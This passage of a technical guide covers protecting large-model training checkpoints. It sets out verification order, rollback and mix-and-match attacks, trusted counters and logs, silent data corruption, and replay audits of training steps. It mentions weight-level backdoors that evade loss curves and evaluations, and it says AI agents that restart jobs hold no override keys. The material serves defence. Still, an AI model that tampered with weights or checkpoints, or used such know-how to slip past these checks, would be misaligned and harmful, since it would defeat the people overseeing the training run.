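For stronger protection, a team can copy some checkpoints from the file system to a locked bucket that another administrator controls. The team can also keep the bucket outside the three large providers. VAST Data sells on-premises storage that supports S3-style locks, and CoreWeave, a GPU cloud provider, supports conditional writes for uploads and copies.

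### Checkpoints altered before they arrive

A lock preserves whatever the storage service receives. If an attacker changes a shard on the training machine's disk after the save but before the upload, S3 will lock the altered shard for seven days, and reading by version identifier will return it. Only comparing the shard with the digest signed at the save would reveal the change.

If the comparison fails, the job can go back to an earlier locked checkpoint. In compliance mode, the team can't delete the false one until its retention period ends, so the loader has to reject it each time the job restarts.

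## Checking a checkpoint before the run resumes

Digests, signatures and version identifiers protect a run only if the restarting job checks them before training on the loaded checkpoint. The loader that checks them should come from the job's container image, along with the public keys it uses. If the loader took the keys from the checkpoint store, an attacker with write access to the store could replace both the keys and the manifest.

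### The order of the checks

A resuming job should do the following:

1. Get the expected run, step and manifest digest from a record outside the checkpoint store.
2. Fetch the manifest, check that the run's coordinator signed it, and compare it with the record.
3. Confirm that the manifest lists every rank that took part in the save, all at the same step.
4. Have each rank read its files into memory, using the version identifiers in the manifest.
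5. Hash the bytes in that memory and compare the digests with the manifest.
6. Deserialize the data from the same memory, which means turning the bytes back into tensors and other objects.

Training resumes only when every rank has reported success for the same manifest. The count in step 3 is the number of ranks that saved the checkpoint, so a job that resumes on 8,192 GPUs still needs all 16,384 shards.

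If the loader swapped the first two steps and took the expected training step from whatever signed manifest it found, it would accept any old checkpoint of the run, because an old manifest's signature is genuine. If it counted the ranks before checking the signature, it might count entries written by an attacker.

Reading the files before counting the ranks mostly wastes time, since the job could transfer terabytes before finding that a shard is missing. Hashing before reading is worse, because the files could change between the two steps (a time-of-check to time-of-use gap). Deserializing before hashing is the most dangerous order, because a pickle file can run an attacker's code as it loads, and that code could make the later check report success.

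The same order works for a peer-memory replica, except that there is no version identifier to request.

### Rollback attacks

An attacker who can't forge a signature may still be able to hide the newest checkpoints and present an older one as the latest. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian et al., 2025) defines a rollback attack on a disk as one that makes reads reflect only the earlier part of what a program wrote. A running program can catch this by comparing the disk with what it holds in memory. After a crash, that memory is gone, and the attack looks like a crash that lost the latest writes. A resuming job is usually in this position. Digests on the same disk don't help, because the attacker can roll them back along with the data.

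At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, repeating an hour of lost training on the example cluster costs about $33,000. An attacker could also bring back a checkpoint that the team had abandoned because someone altered its weights before the job signed them.

The Update Framework's *Security*, a guide to protecting software updates, describes two related attacks. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting files that the client has already seen. A training job that failed every three hours would then resume from the same checkpoint each time and never finish. In a fast-forward attack, the attacker raises the version numbers so far that genuine files look out of date. A false record of step 900,000 could make the loader reject every real checkpoint, so the record of expected steps also needs protection against unauthorized writes.

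### Counters, logs and chains

A trusted counter can only go up. The coordinator puts the next value in each manifest and advances the counter once the checkpoint is complete, and the loader rejects any manifest whose value is lower than the counter's. If the job crashes after the checkpoint is complete but before the counter advances, the newest checkpoint's value is one higher than the counter's, and the loader can safely accept it. If the coordinator advanced the counter first, a crash could leave no checkpoint with a high enough value.

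*Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) suggests building such a counter on a security chip or on several remote machines with protected memory. *CRISP* (2024) attaches counter values to a program's writes. For training, a separate service is better than a chip in one of the training machines, because that machine might fail. The counter should count saves rather than training steps, because the step number falls when a run goes back to an earlier checkpoint.

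An append-only log keeps the digest of every manifest, so the loader can look up the newest one and investigators can see the whole history. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) describes a cloud service that uses such a log to let programs check whether stored data is the latest version. A log's operator might show different versions to different readers. *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (transparency.dev, 2025) describes a remedy in which independent parties countersign the log after checking that entries have only been added.

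A chain of manifests, each containing the digest of the one before, reveals a checkpoint missing from the middle. But if an attacker removes the ten newest checkpoints and their manifests, the remaining chain is still valid, so the job has to store the digest of the newest manifest separately. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a similar approach for files, in which a separate database holds the expected digest of a whole file system, and warns that this database also needs rollback protection.

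For a training run, a log that also records the order of saves is usually the best choice, because it can record why a run returned to an earlier checkpoint. Teams often have good reasons to go back. For example, according to *silent data corruption*, a reference page on these hardware errors, engineers return to a checkpoint and recompute to see whether a strange result recurs. The log entry should name the checkpoint the run is returning to, the later ones it is abandoning, the reason and the people who approved it. The loader then accepts the older checkpoint and rejects the abandoned ones, even though their signatures are still valid.

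Software can automatically approve resuming from a slightly older checkpoint, but it needs a limit on how far back it can go. Without one, an attacker who can damage checkpoints but not forge them could force the run back to any older checkpoint by damaging all the newer ones.

Chu and colleagues distinguish detecting a rollback from resisting it. Detection stops a program from running on old data but may leave it with nothing to run on. A log provides only detection, so the run still needs storage that preserves the newest checkpoint. Their system copies disk writes to other machines, with at most 19% overhead in all but one benchmark.

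### One bad shard at step 50,040

Suppose a job takes six seconds per step and follows the schedule in AWS's sample code, saving to peer memory every 10 steps and to storage every 50. A machine fails shortly after step 50,040. The newest stored checkpoint is from step 50,000, and the peers hold step 50,040. When the ranks check the replicas, one of the 16,384 shards doesn't match its digest.

| Choice | Extra steps lost | Conditions |
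|---|---|---|
| Find another copy of the bad shard from step 50,040 | 0 | A third replica exists, or the shard's own machine still has it in memory |
| Use the previous replicas, from step 50,030 | 10 (1 minute, $546) | The peers haven't overwritten them, and all 16,384 pass |
| Load step 50,000 from storage | 40 (4 minutes, about $2,200) | All the stored shards pass |
| Replace only the bad shard with its version from step 50,000 | None at first sight | Not acceptable |
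| Load the bad shard anyway | None at first sight | Not acceptable |

Whichever option the team chooses, the run also loses the steps it had taken since step 50,040, at most nine. If storage is busy, reading the checkpoint from step 50,000 may take longer than repeating the 40 steps, so it is worth looking for another copy first, but for no more than a few minutes. In every case, the team should remove the machine that supplied the bad shard from the job until it knows what happened.

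Resuming with one shard from step 50,000 and the rest from step 50,040 would start the job from a state that training never produced, though the damage might be small and the run might well survive. The shard covers about 25 million of the model's 405 billion parameters, and at the peak learning rate of the Llama 3 run, 40 steps move each weight by roughly 0.003 at most. But those 25 million parameters would have missed 40 batches of text, and their gradient averages would be 40 steps older than those of the other parameters.

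The security problem is more serious. No signed manifest describes a mixture of shards from different steps, so a loader that allowed one would have to accept each shard on its own. An attacker could then choose a different step for every shard, including steps from the first day of training. The Update Framework calls this a mix-and-match attack.

### What the check costs

The example cluster costs about $546 a minute whether or not it is training. If each of a machine's eight processes hashes its own shard, the check takes less than 0.2 seconds and costs less than $2. With only one thread per machine, it takes 1.4 seconds and costs $13.

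The slower check would add about $6,000 to a $42 million GPU bill over a 54-day run with as many interruptions as Llama 3's.

A poorly designed check could cost far more. If one thread hashed the whole checkpoint while all the other machines waited, each resume would take 47 minutes longer and cost an extra $26,000. Reading every file twice, once to check it and once to load it, could also add many minutes when storage is slow.

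### Who may override a failed check

If a check fails when nobody is available to decide what to do next, the cluster sits idle at $33,000 an hour. That gives an engineer on call at night a strong reason to switch verification off and restart. If the loader has a setting for this, anyone who can change it can get an altered checkpoint loaded. Verification may also stay off in the job's configuration, so every later automatic restart skips the check.

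Automatically falling back to the newest checkpoint that passes removes most of this pressure. For the remaining cases, a good basis for a rule is The Update Framework, which recommends requiring signatures from several keys and letting trust expire. Two people could sign each override, at least one of them from outside the training team. Each override would name one manifest and be valid for one resume. Training jobs and the AI agents that restart them shouldn't hold either key.

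The rule should also limit what an override can do. Two people might reasonably approve going back to a much older checkpoint or resuming while the log is unavailable, but they shouldn't be able to approve data that fails its digest check, since they can't know what it contains. If no good copy is left, the team can examine the damaged one on an isolated machine.

### Tampering or accident

A failed digest check shows that the bytes changed after the rank hashed them, but not how. A single flipped bit, a block of zeros or a file that ends too early suggests an accident. Changes that follow the boundaries of particular neurons suggest tampering, especially if the new values look plausible. An unexpected second version of the file in the storage logs also suggests tampering.

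The team can also check the altered shard against the checksum that S3 stored with it. If they match, the shard was already different when it reached S3, which rules out later damage on S3's disks.

The team can test directly for a single flipped bit if it has kept a digest of every 64 KB chunk. A program takes the chunk that fails and flips each of its 524,288 bits in turn, hashing the chunk after each flip. At 2 GB/s this takes about 17 seconds on one thread. If a hash matches the signed digest, only that bit had changed, and flipping it has repaired the shard. An attacker could also flip a single bit, so the team should still treat the failure as possible tampering until logs or hardware tests explain it.

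When the digests match but training behaves strangely, a faulty GPU is a more likely cause than a changed file. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored 35 million GPU-hours of ByteDance's training with a detector that slowed it by 0.86%. They found 18 incidents of silent corruption and 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a 54-day run on 16,384 GPUs would have about 11 incidents, compared with the six Meta recorded.

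The faults that Lei and colleagues found all recurred on the same devices, so it makes sense to test a suspect GPU. But one clean test proves little, because when they ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, only one run went wrong. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes a more targeted test that repeats the exact work that triggered the failure, on the same data. ByteDance has used it to deal with 40 incidents. The team should run such tests on freshly installed software, because an intruder's changes to the old software could also cause errors that recur on the same machine.

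### What loss curves and evaluations can reveal

A run that goes back from step 50,040 to step 50,000 repeats 40 steps on the same text. Its loss, the measure of prediction error, should closely match the values in the old logs. Comparing them takes almost no extra compute and can reveal large changes to the weights. Altered optimizer state could show up only after the first repeated step, because the job calculates that step's loss before it updates any weights.

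The effect of silent corruption on the loss varies widely. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* reports harmless noise, short spikes, invalid numbers and lasting changes to the weights. In its tests on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, repeating the latest step after an alarm limited the damage. Lei and colleagues warn that normal fluctuations in the loss can hide corruption.

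The number of changed values doesn't reliably predict the effect on the loss. In *TrainSDC*, unprotected training diverged when the researchers corrupted 100,000 elements. A Lazarus backdoor in a model the size of the largest Llama 3 would change more than three times as many weights with almost no effect on the loss. Evaluations would probably miss it too. A sudden drop in scores is a good reason to investigate, but normal scores are weak evidence that nobody has altered the model.

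### Checkpoints supported by repeated computation

A checkpoint can match its digests and still contain the results of a faulty computation. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that uses repeated computations to decide which checkpoints are safe to resume from.

SCOUT uses the model copies in data-parallel training. Between training steps, it gives GPUs that run the same part of the model the same input and random-number state. Each GPU runs one layer forward and backward and reduces its results to 64-bit fingerprints. If more than half the GPUs produce the same fingerprints, SCOUT flags the rest, so it needs at least three GPUs to identify a faulty one. If the job has split the weights among the GPUs, they first gather the full layer, as they do in normal training.

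In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, one clean check is enough to approve the in-memory checkpoints that follow it. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so the calculations vary and SCOUT needs a catalog of checks. SCOUT saves a candidate checkpoint after a clean pass through the catalog, but marks it as verified only after a second clean pass, because a fault could have begun during the first pass after the relevant check had run.

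If SCOUT finds corruption or can't reach one of the machines, the job resumes from the verified checkpoint. After a hang, SCOUT runs its full catalog of checks and uses the latest in-memory checkpoint only if every check passes. With 16 checks in the catalog and one check every 20 steps, the verified checkpoint would be 320 to 640 steps old. Going back that far would cost a mixture-of-experts run on the example cluster roughly $17,500 to $35,000.

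In Wang's tests, SCOUT traced all 344 injected numerical errors to the right GPU, including 64 that were nearly invisible. It raised no false alarms in 30 runs without faults, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several percent. In the recovery tests, SCOUT rejected the corrupted checkpoint and restored the previous state bit for bit. The main tests used a three-layer model on 16 GPUs and faults injected by software. Wang estimates that checking three inputs every 20 steps would slow a 50-layer model by about 0.3%, but didn't measure the slowdown at production scale.

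SCOUT is a poor defense against an intruder. Its vote relies on ranks reporting their true fingerprints, and it can't detect an error that all of them share. If a job loads an altered shard, every GPU calculates correctly from the same altered weights, so the fingerprints match. SCOUT does confirm before loading that all ranks hold the same checkpoint version, which prevents a job from accidentally mixing steps.

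### Re-running selected steps

An intruder may change a rank's state before the rank hashes it. Repeating some of the training steps from the recorded starting point, on machines the intruder doesn't control, can expose the change because the repeated steps won't produce the recorded result.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a signed chain with a record for every training step. Each record contains short fingerprints of the weights and optimizer state before and after the step, plus a hash of the training data. The end of one step has to match the start of the next, so an edit between steps should break the chain. To catch false updates within a step, the software records the results, then picks about 1% of the steps at random and repeats them.

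If repeating a false step always exposes it, the probability that $k$ false steps all escape is

$$(1-p)^k$$

where $p$ is the share of steps repeated. With $p = 0.01$, a single false step escapes 99% of the time, 100 escape 37% of the time, and 459 escape 1% of the time. The method is therefore much better at catching sustained cheating than one false update. The guarantee is also weaker for changes that leave the fingerprint of the weights intact, because the software then compares only one weight chosen at random, along with the optimizer state. Liu and Sharma tried to create such changes in a 100-million-parameter model, and the fingerprint still detected every version they report.

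The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a 2.02-billion-parameter model. Its guarantee assumes that nobody can forge the program that signs the records, that the verifier knows the starting state, and that each run gets only one attempt. The practical version hides the signing program's workings but runs it on the trainer's own machine, where an intruder with root access might defeat it. An aborted run also counts as a failed attempt, so a job that crashes every few hours would probably need a new chain after each resume, starting from a checkpoint that has passed the other checks.

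*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) covers the case where a customer pays an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The provider records every step, saves regular checkpoints and seals all the records before the auditor chooses what to check. The auditor then loads the last checkpoint before each chosen step and repeats the training up to that step.

If the auditor checks $s$ of $N$ steps at random and $k$ of them would fail, the probability of catching at least one is

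$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-k}{s}}{\binom{N}{s}}$$

Checking 10 of 200 steps at random has a 5% chance of catching a single bad step, and a 41% chance of catching at least one if ten are bad. ReplayAudit concentrates on steps with unusual losses or weight changes to improve these odds. In two tests with tampered learning rates, this cut the audit time needed for a 90% chance of selecting a bad step by 49% and 67%. For skipped updates, which didn't stand out in the records, it took 38% longer. The researchers decided how many steps to check using their knowledge of the attacks, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

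In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues planted two false reports and a skipped update in a 100-step run. A random audit caught one of the false reports and stopped there. Separate checks of the other two steps caught the second false report and the skipped update. The random audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

A successful audit covers only the intervals the auditor replayed. If an intruder edits the weights just before the run saves a checkpoint, all later steps will replay correctly, and only a replay of the interval ending at that checkpoint will reveal the change. The replay also has to match the original run bit for bit. Xia and colleagues achieved this for all 2,100 steps they tested on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using the same type of GPU and the same software. The settings and record-keeping this required slowed training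 of the 7-billion-parameter model by 13.4% to 49.9%.

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went further and trained a model whose steps anyone can repeat exactly on different kinds of hardware, including ordinary processors. Their software fixes the order of every addition because rounding makes the result depend on that order. The run cost about five times as much as one with optimized PyTorch, and hashing the full state added about six seconds to each step. They consider exact replay worthwhile because a few data points can create a backdoor that statistical checks miss.

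None of these methods has been tried on a run like the example. If the percentages carried over, ReplayAudit's slowdown would add between $5.7 million and $21 million to the $42 million GPU bill, and Training Witnesses would add up to $8 million. Those sums are hard to justify if the main threat is someone who can write to storage, since a digest check stops that attacker for about $6,000. They are easier to justify if outsiders have to trust the result, or if the team suspects an intruder on the training machines.

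### Responding to a failed check

The team should immediately suspend the credentials that could have written to the altered copy, then preserve the evidence. It should start with copies in peer memory, which disappear when a machine restarts or the next save overwrites them. The team should save the altered shard, its manifest and the relevant logs to a separate account, place holds on the stored versions, and turn off automatic cleanup. Someone also has to set the suspect machine aside, because recovery software may try to repair it or return it to the pool of spares.

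Which checkpoint is safe to resume from depends on what the intruder could reach. If they could write only to storage or to replicas, any checkpoint that matches its signed manifest is safe, and the run can use the newest. If they reached a training machine or the signing service, a valid signature from that period doesn't prove that a checkpoint is good, and the team has to go back to one saved before the earliest sign of the intrusion. If the training is exactly reproducible, the team can compare the new digests with the old signed ones as the run repeats the lost steps, and the first difference shows when the state changed.

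Repeating a full day of training would cost about $786,000, so it is worth checking the logs to narrow down when the intrusion began. A spare cluster can also repeat several suspect intervals in parallel, each from its own checkpoint.

Before the run resumes, the team should reinstall the affected machines and replace every credential they held, including storage keys, certificates and access to the signing service. It should work from a machine the intruder couldn't reach, or the new credentials may be stolen too. The loader also needs a list of revoked identities and the time from which to reject their signatures. Finally, the team should record the chosen checkpoint in the log and mark the suspect ones as abandoned, so that the next automatic restart can't load them.
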